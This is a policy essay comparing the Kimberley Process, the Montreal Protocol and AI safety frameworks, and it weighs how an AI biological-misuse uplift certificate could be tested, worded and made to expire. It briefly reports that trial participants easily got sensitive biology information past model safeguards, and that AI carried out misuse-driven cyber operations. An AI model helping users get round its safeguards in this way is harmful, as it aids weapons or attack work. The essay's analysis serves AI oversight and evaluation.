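One remedy for over-reading is to tell people what a certificate leaves out, but general education about labels has a mixed record. Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto (2021), in *Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products*, asked 412 business students in Spain about two official labels on bananas. One was the EU's organic logo. The other certifies that a product comes from a particular region and has qualities linked to that region, but makes no environmental claim. About half of the students had heard a 15-minute talk on such labels two weeks earlier.

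The talk helped students recognise what the organic logo meant. But the students who heard it credited the regional label with about as many environmental qualities as the other students did, and in both groups those who trusted the label more also thought it greener. Lanero and colleagues concluded that information had not prevented the bias. Their experiment is a weak test of a printed warning because the students had to remember a talk instead of reading a sentence beside the logo. It also had no unlabelled banana for comparison. The review *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior* finds that the research it covers discusses the halo effect more often than it tests it by experiment.

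Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. In a 2011 study, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults and found that 39 percent thought the Food and Drug Administration approved only "extremely effective" drugs, while a quarter thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects. The researchers asked people to choose between a drug known only to lower cholesterol and one known to reduce heart attacks. Among those who read a short explanation that a better test result may not mean better health, 71 percent chose the drug known to reduce heart attacks, compared with 59 percent of those who did not.

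Disclaimers on American dietary supplements have worked less well. Sellers who make certain health claims must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated those claims. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded, in the title of their paper, that these disclaimers "do not reliably communicate the intended issues". One difference is that people given the drug explanation learned how to use the information to make their choice. Those who read the supplement disclaimer learn only that an agency has not evaluated a claim, and they may not know why that matters.

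It may also help to mark both what has been checked and what has not. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people trusted the headlines without warnings more. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, since readers could then see that an unmarked headline was unchecked. A misuse certificate could do something similar by listing fraud, discrimination and surveillance as "not tested" beside the result for biological weapons. In the climate experiments by Hagmann and his colleagues, admitting a measure's limits did little to reduce support for it, so a developer might lose little by printing such a list.

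## Whether a narrow scope can be widened later

A printed list of untested harms would matter less if the certifier later began testing for them. Participants in the Kimberley Process have been trying to widen their scheme since at least 2011, but they have never added a harm to the definition of conflict diamonds. They have set up a secretariat, revised their review visits and tightened the paperwork. Supporters of narrow schemes often expect a different course, in which governments start with the harm that everyone condemns, show that the controls work, and then add others.

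### The American attempt of 2012

A proposal for human rights language failed at the 2011 plenary, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process at a Crossroads*. The United States chaired the Process in 2012, and its ambassador, Gillian Milovanovic, concentrated on the definition of conflict diamonds. Rapaport's *Changing the Definition of Conflict Diamonds* gives the State Department's wording, which would have added diamonds directly related to "armed conflict or other situations of violence". This wording didn't specify a perpetrator, so it could have covered soldiers as well as rebels.

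Milovanovic tried to reassure governments that saw themselves as targets. In an August letter on the Kimberley Process (2012) website, she limited the idea to violence whose link to diamonds could be demonstrated and verified by outsiders, and she excluded isolated incidents. Officials could apply the rule mine by mine, so violence at one site would not have to stop a whole country's trade. In November she told a conference in Zimbabwe that Kimberley participants would first assess a case with the country concerned, then offer help, and restrict certificates from the site only if the help failed, according to the Kimberley Process (2012) transcript.

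Even this proposal was fairly narrow, since it would have left human rights in general, child labour and financial transparency out of certification. It might have covered villagers whom soldiers forced to dig at Marange, but not boys in Kasai who dug to pay their school fees.

The plenary in Washington that November ended without an agreed text. JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Approves Administrative Support, Delays Decision on Definition* (2012) reports that Milovanovic still saw progress, because members who had refused to discuss the definition were now willing to. The next chair, Welile Nhlapo of South Africa, was more cautious. In Rapaport's *Can The KP Be Saved?*, he warns participants not to be "overzealous" and points out that peace and security are the UN Security Council's responsibility. Alan Martin of Partnership Africa Canada said campaigners would look to the OECD instead.

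Zimbabwe's mines minister, Obert Mpofu, called the American proposal a political ploy to control producers, and African Manager reported that other African producers supported Zimbabwe. The Institute for Security Studies' *Diamonds are not necessarily forever* explains that most African governments suspected the critics of trying to cut off Zimbabwe's revenue or bring about "regime change". Their suspicion was understandable, since the United States was itself sanctioning Zimbabwean diamonds while it chaired the scheme. But Zimbabwe also had an obvious interest in keeping violence by its own army out of the definition.

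### From Brussels to Gaborone

The next attempt went much further and was close to what Human Rights Watch had wanted. At the Brussels plenary in November 2018, Canada presented a text that both the industry and the civil society coalition supported. Rapaport's *WDC Issues Definition of Conflict Diamonds* quotes it as covering "public security forces" as well as private armed groups that used diamonds to enrich themselves through extortion, illegal control or the dispossession of people. The text also covered stones obtained through widespread violence, forced labour or the worst forms of child labour.

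Other governments resisted strongly, IPIS reported, and a three-year reform cycle ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a new definition. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in its *KP CSC Closing Speech* (2019) that the scheme "merely serves to protect state interests against rebels". Participants also put off a decision on a permanent secretariat, according to IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019). Three years later they agreed to set one up in Botswana, so consensus could eventually produce new institutions.

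The Kimberley Process also adopted principles for responsible sourcing in 2021 that mention human rights (MID Diamonds, *KP Plenary Agrees on Review and Reform Cycle*, 2022), but the test for a certificate stayed the same.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then made the definition harder to change. The National's *Diamond watchdog split on definition of conflict gems that could implicate Russia* (2022) reports that the Russian state holds 33 percent of Alrosa, a mining company that produced about 30 percent of the world's diamonds in 2021. Ukraine and its Western supporters wanted the scheme to discuss the war. In a letter described in The Gazette's *Russia avoids ousting from Kimberly Process in Kasane*, they also asked participants to stop certifying Russian stones and to end the "stifling consensus model".

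Participants at the November 2022 plenary in Gaborone, Botswana, did not start negotiating a new definition. Russia and Belarus objected to putting the war on the agenda, as the European Commission's *The Plenary of the Kimberly Process adopts a final Communiqué in Botswana* (2022) records. Venezuela and the Central African Republic were among the countries that joined them. The agenda requires consensus, so their objection was enough to block the item. Participants argued until nearly dawn about how to mention the disagreement, and left the definition to another three-year reform cycle.

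### The 2025 drafts

The next proposal came in May 2025 from the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of African diamond-mining countries. It suggested extending the definition from rebel movements to armed groups in general and to people and organisations under UN Security Council sanctions. The World Diamond Council thought this could bring agreement, but Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Makes Headway in Expanding ‘Conflict Diamond’ Definition* quotes the Kimberley Process chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, as saying that participants were "still some distance from consensus". The sanctions clause would not have helped with Ukraine, because Russia can veto Security Council sanctions on itself.

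The civil society coalition replied that participants still could not name the main perpetrators of violence in diamond areas. The coalition listed these as government forces, private security companies and mercenaries, according to Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*. By November, negotiators had added private security companies and mercenaries to the draft, but not government forces.

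| Text | Whose violence it covered | Labour abuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Anyone's, if it was systematic and linked to diamonds | No |
| Canada and the World Diamond Council, 2018 | State security forces and private armed groups | Forced labour, worst forms of child labour |
| African producers, May 2025 | Armed groups; people and organisations under UN sanctions | No |
| Draft at Dubai, November 2025 | Militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies, other non-state groups | No |
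| EU position at Dubai | State forces as well | Not mentioned |

The Dubai plenary of 17–21 November 2025 ended in deadlock. According to Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025), Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused the draft definition. Most of them would probably have welcomed it as a step forward a few years earlier.

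The EU's diplomatic service gave its reasons in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025). It wanted the definition to include diamonds linked to armed conflict or to widespread violence by states, and it regretted that participants could not even discuss how Russian diamonds were paying for the war. Hans Merket of IPIS thought the outcome was certain from the start, and says in JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. European governments could blame the existing wording on negotiators in 2002, but they would have had to defend a new exemption for states as their own choice, during the war.

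African producers said they had drafted the text to avoid infringing participants' sovereignty, which they considered a legal matter beyond the scheme's responsibility. Jeffay (2025), in *Conflict Diamonds*, reports that they also accused the EU of trying to bypass the scheme. Feriel Zerouki of the World Diamond Council argued that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should adopt the UN's phrase "non-state armed groups". Bin Sulayem (2025), in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, argued that countries that had profited from blood diamonds were now denying Africa a reform it wanted.

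The producers had reason to want some change, since a certificate against a rare harm does little to reassure buyers. Their association's director, Ellah Muchemwa, told JCK that diamond revenue was falling and that there were far fewer rebel movements than 20 years earlier.

Jaff Bamenjo, who led the civil society coalition, answered the sovereignty argument by pointing out that Ukraine had sovereignty too, and that another participant was attacking it with diamond money. This is a good argument for covering invasion but a weaker one for covering violence at home, because a government can consistently accept a rule against invading its neighbours while objecting to foreign officials judging its police. A text that treated the two separately might have been more acceptable to African producers, though Russia would still have had strong reason to refuse it.

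Bamenjo also disputed the industry's claim that a few governments had blocked the will of the rest. "Vetoes came from all sides", he told the plenary (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*, 2025). He said many participants had in effect argued that violence is a problem only when states are not responsible for it. The six refused a text that left out state forces, but many other participants would have refused to include them.

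A year later, in New Delhi, Ronnie VanderLinden of the World Diamond Council told participants that "we don't need three more years of back and forth". On 4 December 2026 he reported that the definition was still open and that the industry would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take it up, according to IDEX Online. The civil society coalition said participants could not agree even on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia's use of diamond revenue. According to IANS, participants did agree on four administrative matters: how to fund the secretariat, its 2027 budget, what to do if there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as chair for 2028.

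### How consensus protects the old definition

The scheme's founding text does not define consensus. It says only that if participants cannot reach it, the chair "is to conduct consultations". *Paddles for Kimberley* points out that the word can mean general agreement, but some participants took it to mean that everyone must agree, and participants now follow that reading. A working paper of August 2001 had offered the option of a majority decision if consensus failed, but the negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure and dropped the idea.

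Unanimity is hard to reach even when most governments favour a change. Suppose that each of 60 participants has a 95 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent. If only three-quarters had to accept, the text would almost certainly pass. Real governments negotiate in blocs, so this is only an illustration.

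Governments are also most likely to refuse a wider definition that would condemn their own conduct, as it would have for Zimbabwe in 2012 or Russia after 2022. Under consensus, such a government can block the change alone. It may not have to object, because others can foresee the objection and leave the disputed words out of the draft. Rules on budgets or review visits don't condemn any particular government's conduct, which helps explain why participants have managed to change them.

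Bruffaerts (2015), in *A Diamantine Struggle*, puts more weight on the debate itself, blaming the failure to widen the definition on manipulation of the arguments within the scheme. Skilful argument may explain why so many governments sided with Zimbabwe, but a single refusal would have been enough to cause the deadlock.

Because decisions require consensus, participants can also block them over disputes that have little to do with diamonds. In 2025 Israel blocked Qatar's bid to become chair. Zerouki complained to the trade magazine Jeweller that any government could veto the new definition for reasons unrelated to the scheme.

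Majority voting would probably have changed the result in Dubai, but not in the way many critics want. Bin Sulayem counted 30 participants in favour of the draft. If only those 30 and the six opponents had voted, the draft would have had 83 percent support, enough for a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. But its definition would still not have covered soldiers, so it would have excluded the army's killings at Marange. The EU's version might well have lost a vote, because many participants wanted to exempt states.

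Even if participants agreed on a wider definition, they could also veto a decision that a particular war fitted it. The civil society coalition warned in Dubai that somebody would veto any such decision. Under the Kimberley Process text, replacing consensus with voting would itself require consensus, so a government that benefits from its veto can block the change.

### How the ozone treaty widened

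The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can widen a narrow agreement. They signed it to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. It first limited eight chemicals, mainly gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers, and it now controls nearly 100.

The *Montreal Protocol* has an *adjustment* procedure for speeding up cuts in chemicals already on its list. Members receive a proposal at least six months before they meet. They must make every effort to reach consensus, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority "as a last resort". At first, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. According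 to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the result binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is closer to adding a harm to a certificate. Two-thirds of the members voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1997 amendment, for example, needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, according to a notice in the University of Oregon treaty database. A reluctant government can therefore stay out of a new control for a time, but it can't stop the others from adopting it. The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, which gives them a reason to join later.

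The most striking change was the addition of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which members agreed to in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. These gases do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Companies had adopted them largely because the treaty was phasing out the older gases, so governments were correcting a displacement that their own rule had helped cause. The change took seven years from the first proposals in 2009 because several countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, long resisted formal negotiations.

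The voting rule was only one of the treaty's advantages. Members have adopted adjustments by consensus, without using the two-thirds vote. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise, but nobody can measure how much.

The Montreal Protocol also dealt with an easier subject than the Kimberley Process does. A government could accept limits on refrigerants without admitting that its soldiers had committed crimes. Scientists could measure ozone and the gases that destroy it, and the treaty required regular scientific assessments, so members argued from shared evidence. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Developing countries got extra time, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped them switch. A similar fund could pay for mine inspections in Congo, but few governments would want to compensate army officers for losing a diamond field.

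Industry structure explains less of the difference. A few large companies dominated both trades, and in 2018 the diamond industry supported the wider definition, but governments blocked it.

### AI frameworks that grew and shrank

An AI developer can change the scope of its own safety framework without anyone else's consent. This avoids the Kimberley deadlock, but the developer can also remove a harm from the scope as easily as it can add one.

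OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, it rated only persuasion above low risk. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked risks. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier for further research.

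The company reasonably argued that persuasion did not fit a framework for sudden, severe and measurable dangers. But the new arrangements, which no outside body had to approve, removed the persuasion threshold that could delay a model's release.

Others soon moved in the opposite direction. The EU's Code of Practice, published that July, requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed it, so within about three months the company had promised a regulator to assess much the same danger it had taken off its own list. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

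In October 2025, OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing models. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. The lawsuit may have influenced the decision, though OpenAI presented the change as part of its work with clinicians. These tests are separate from its framework for catastrophic risks, so OpenAI can test for a harm without adding it to that framework.

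Official bodies have also changed which risks they cover. The first draft of the EU code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer one of the risks that every developer had to assess, and some members of the European Parliament protested. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time it gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers could both narrow and widen the institute's scope without persuading any other country.

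| Scheme | Who can add a harm | Who can block the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | All participants together | Any participant |
| Montreal Protocol (new chemicals) | Two-thirds of members voting | More than a third of members voting; any member can decline to ratify |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, through a new drafting process | No single company, though any can refuse to sign |
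| EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | The European Commission, within areas the Act sets | The European Parliament or the Council |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature and governor | A majority in either chamber, or usually the governor |

From January 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine the companies that the state's frontier AI law covers. The law does not require the same yearly review for its definition of catastrophic risk, so officials will have no regular occasion to ask whether it covers the right harms.

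SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to quietly drop a risk from its framework. A large developer doesn't need permission to make a material change, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for its list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission can add a use if it poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove one only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. OpenAI did not have to meet such a test before it stopped tracking persuasion. Parliament or the Council can object to either change to the EU list.

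## What a biological misuse certificate for AI would repeat

A certifier that can add harms to its list still needs a sound test for each one. Suppose an outside body certified that the public version of an AI model gives people no more than a stated amount of help towards making a biological weapon. Nobody was issuing such a certificate in December 2026, but research teams had run several trials that show what a certifier could test and how confidently it could state the result.

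### Testing for uplift

Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless laboratory tasks that need similar general skills and compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Both groups had the internet, but one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had AI tools blocked. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, and the people who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

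In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The trial doesn't support certifying "no uplift", because only nine people across both groups succeeded and the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 2.62. The trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

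A certifier should therefore compare its limit with the top of the plausible range. Otherwise developers would be most likely to pass with the smallest trials, because small trials rarely find a significant difference. The 2025 models would have passed a limit of three times the success rate without AI but failed a limit of twice that rate, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks. Under the twofold limit, a standard sample-size formula shows that a trial with equally hard tasks would need about 920 people to have an 80 percent chance of clearing a model that gave no help. Easier tasks would reduce that number but reveal less about the difficult steps.

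The choice of task matters as much as the size of the trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Under a threefold limit, models of the same generation would thus pass a test based on laboratory work but fail one based on computer problems.

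Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a partial explanation. They reviewed the records of the Active Site trial and found that models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, so some failures that looked like clumsy laboratory work had started with that advice.

A test of a model "as released" also has to include its safeguards. The Active Site trial ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. Filters may help less than developers hope, since 89.6 percent of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic also lists monitoring after the event, access controls, rapid response and protection against model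 theft as safeguards. A trial with novices can't test most of these, so the certifier would have to inspect the company as well.

The comparison group is also hard to choose, because uplift means help beyond what other tools provide. *STREAM*, a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI, which makes a group without AI harder to create (*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025)). If certifiers let the comparison group use any AI already on the market, each new model will seem to add little, and every model could pass because similar ones exist. A certificate would need a fixed comparison, such as the internet without AI.

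Some researchers doubt that these trials should produce a pass or a fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the trials should describe how AI changes the way people work, instead of treating uplift as a yes-or-no question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. These are good reasons to publish the full results beside any certificate. But a hospital or ministry has to make a yes-or-no choice about using a model, and a plain upper limit would help it more than a long description.

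### Wording and expiry

An honest certificate might read as follows. The model, dates and limit are invented.

> In a trial that ended on 30 April 2027, novices using Model X with its public safeguards were at most twice as likely to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks as novices who had the internet without AI. Twice as likely is the top of the plausible range. The certificate lapses on 31 October 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, weakens its safeguards or connects new tools to it. The trial did not include trained scientists or people using several AI models together. The certifier did not test for help with other weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance or any other harm.

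The six months come from a proposal by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, during which developers launched four new frontier models. METR's post, by a researcher who worked on the trial, therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmark tests for each release in between. The quick tests are a weak point because high scores may not mean that a model helps novices in the laboratory. In early 2025 a leading model beat 94 percent of virologists at solving problems in their own specialties, yet novices with models of that generation did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. A certifier could rely on a benchmark only after several trials had shown how well it predicts what people can actually do.

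The certificate would also need to lapse when circumstances change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption fails. One common cause is what they call "configuration drift", in which the developer keeps the same model but loosens a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' requests to another model. Even if the developer changes nothing, users may learn to get more out of a model, and other companies may build laboratory tools around it.

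An old result can also mislead people about newer models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held back novices in 2025. The 2025 trial is still good evidence about the models it tested, but most people who cite it want to know about current models.

### What the certificate would leave open

Much biological risk would fall outside a certificate about novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved researchers. A trial with experts would be harder to run, since experts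 are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience, which a novice-only threshold would do.

The certificate also would not cover people who combine models. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues could check one model's answer against another's, as a determined attacker would. Two models might each pass on their own but together give more help than either certificate allows.

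Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the notable misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and "distillation", which means using a model's answers to train a rival. A biological certificate would cover only one of these. Anthropic chose the cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. But they do show the danger of certifying only a company's most capable model, since all except one, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's other models.

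Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits as a whole to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence. Biological weapons are one item under misuse. They still accept that a single audit may cover only a particular area, provided that the auditor presents the result in the context of the whole company.

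### Two ways for a certificate to fail

Researchers had described the general problem before chatbots were in wide use. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on company certificates and seven early AI programmes and proposals, and distinguished two kinds of failure. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, the certificate is inaccurate because the holder doesn't meet the criteria. In *means-ends decoupling*, the holder meets the criteria, but the certificate still doesn't achieve its purpose.

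The Kimberley Process has failed in both ways. Ghana's certificates for smuggled Ivorian diamonds were false. Zimbabwe's certificates for diamonds from Marange could be accurate and still leave out the forced labour, though this counts as a failure only if the scheme was meant to stop atrocities as well as rebel finance. A biological certificate would become false if the developer weakened its filters the day after the test. If novices were never the main danger, even an accurate certificate would leave the main danger out.

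Efforts to prevent one failure can cause the other. Cihon and colleagues thought the wide scope of a planned Danish label for data security and ethics might encourage companies to consider problems as a whole. But they thought it might also make the label less accurate, since companies would struggle to meet so many criteria and explain them to outsiders. A narrow certificate is easier to keep accurate but may miss its purpose. Cihon and colleagues also warned of a "waterbed effect", another name for displacement.

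Later work has looked for lessons in other trades. *Design-by-Analogy* (Faveri and Auld, 2024), for example, looks at environmental, farming and banking schemes. The most useful addition is probably the concept of an "abstraction error" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor makes this error by examining one part correctly and then drawing a conclusion about the whole. A certificate for one model and one harm can lead its readers to make the same error, even if the certifier never does.

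### Why a cyber certificate would differ

A cyber certificate would take less work to test, since testers can run a model on practice networks and score the result by computer. But the result would be harder to interpret, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A model that passed a strict limit on hacking skill would also be a poor tool for security teams. A better certificate would cover how well a developer controls access to strong hacking abilities and detects their abuse.

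A trial with novices would also miss much of the danger. Many attackers were already capable, so Anthropic judges cyber uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attack. In most of its cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. People did so little of the work that comparing them with and without AI would reveal little.

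Dual use is a problem in biology too. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research it had stopped was legitimate. The problem is smaller than in cybersecurity, because most people never need advanced help with dangerous pathogens, whereas almost every organisation with a computer needs someone to look for its security flaws.

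### Stones and models

If a rough diamond came from a district without rebels, nothing a later owner does can change that, so an accurate certificate stays accurate. A certificate for an AI model is partly a forecast of what its users will do. A model has millions of users, and the same version may help one person design a vaccine and another plan a crime. The certificate can therefore be correct when issued and wrong a month later, even if no one lied.

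An AI certifier has one advantage over officials in Antwerp, who can check only a stone's paperwork. A certifier with access to a model can retest it whenever doubts arise and have a second laboratory repeat the work. This makes it easier to correct a certificate when the model changes, provided the developer keeps that access open.

An outside AI certifier would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in the Kimberley Process, where governments certify their own exports. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification low for accuracy because of this kind of conflict. But under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. A British government blog, RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), warns of a "race to the bottom" in which poor certificates damage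 trust in good ones too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Such rules would further reduce the number of qualified auditors, which is already too small.

The largest difference is legal. An exporter who is refused a Kimberley certificate loses nearly the whole legal market, but a developer whose model failed a voluntary biological test could release it anyway. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copies after a later test. METR therefore limits its six-monthly proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse.

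A voluntary AI certificate would reach fewer of the dangerous cases than the Kimberley certificate does, because the developers most likely to apply are those already taking care. It would also be less likely to shut out small producers. But if governments made it compulsory, a small developer might struggle to pay for a $1.9 million trial, much as a digger in Sierra Leone would struggle to prove decent working conditions. Governments or a pooled industry fund could pay, and testing several models in one trial would spread the cost.

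### How much neglect would cancel the benefit

Even if a certificate causes some neglect of other harms, it may still do more good than harm. The following numbers are invented to show how the sum works. Suppose help with biological weapons causes 40 units of expected harm a year and all other AI misuse causes 60. A certificate that halves the first saves 20 units. If it also makes people neglect the other harms, it still does net good unless those harms rise by more than 20 units, or a third of 60. In general:

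Break-even rise in other harms = cut in the named harm × named harm ÷ other harms

Here the cut is a fraction, such as 0.5 for a half.

| Invented case | Named harm | Other harms | Cut in named harm | Units saved | Break-even rise in other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 60 | 50% | 20 | 33% |
| Named harm dominates | 80 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 200% |
| Named harm is small | 10 | 90 | 50% | 5 | 6% |
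| Certificate works poorly | 40 | 60 | 10% | 4 | 7% |
| Small harm, poor certificate | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1 | 1% |

A rise in other harms should count against a biological misuse certificate only if the certificate causes it. If fraud grows by 40 percent because AI gets cheaper, that growth should not count. The certificate could also reduce other harms by leading developers to build monitoring that catches fraudsters too.

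A 50 percent cut in biological risk is optimistic for a voluntary scheme. If certified models account for 60 percent of the risk and the certificate halves that share, total biological risk falls by 30 percent, and a 20 percent rise in other harms cancels the gain. If a third of the people it stops then move to uncertified models, a rise of about 13 percent is enough to cancel it. The certificate could even increase biological risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely.

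The size of the named harm is even harder to settle. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. A quarter answered 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter answered 1 percent or more.

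Suppose the median forecast corresponds to the 40 units in the starting case. With a forecast of 0.005 percent, the named harm is less than one unit, and a rise of about 0.5 percent in other harms would cancel the benefit of halving it. With a forecast of 1 percent, the named harm is 133 units, and other harms would have to more than double to cancel the benefit. The certificate is close to pointless or clearly worthwhile, depending on which informed forecaster is right. These figures leave out disagreement about how many people an outbreak would kill and how much of the risk comes from AI.

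The forecasters did raise their median forecast, to 0.7 percent, when asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. If a certificate could undo all of that increase, it would cut the risk by more than half, so the starting assumption isn't absurd. But a world in which AI helps novices that much would probably differ in other dangerous ways, and limiting one kind of help would not remove those dangers. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they learned the real results and saw one another's forecasts, so trials may be worth running even if nobody bases a certificate on them.

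Ten years of experience with a biological certificate would probably not show whether it worked. If the yearly chance of an outbreak caused by AI misuse is 0.3 percent, a certificate that halved it would raise the chance of ten years without one from about 97 to 98.5 percent. With diamonds, researchers could at least count battles near the fields before and after the Kimberley Process began in 2003.

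### Design remedies and what they cost

Since nobody can measure the balance well, a designer should try to limit both kinds of failure. The easiest step is to name the certificate after the harm it covers, such as "novice biology uplift certificate" instead of "AI safety certificate". Developers would find that name harder to advertise, and fewer might volunteer. The name would not be enough by itself. "Conflict-free" also refers to a specific harm, yet some jewellers have used it as though it covered working conditions.

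A printed list of exclusions goes further, and the experiments on labels suggest that marking what nobody has tested can help. The list has to be short enough to read, so the certifier must decide which exclusions matter most. Readers may then assume that anything missing from the list has passed. A final line saying that the certificate covers only biological misuse would reduce that risk, though many readers won't get to the end.

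Separate certificates for separate harms would let a buyer see that a model had passed on biology and had no result on fraud. Cihon and colleagues recommended this approach for a planned engineers' scheme, with distinct marks for transparency, accountability and bias. But each mark needs its own experts and tests. Developers could collect the easy marks, and four badges might reassure people more than one would. Harms that are hard to test for, such as fraud, might never get a mark, and buyers could wrongly assume that untested harms posed no danger.

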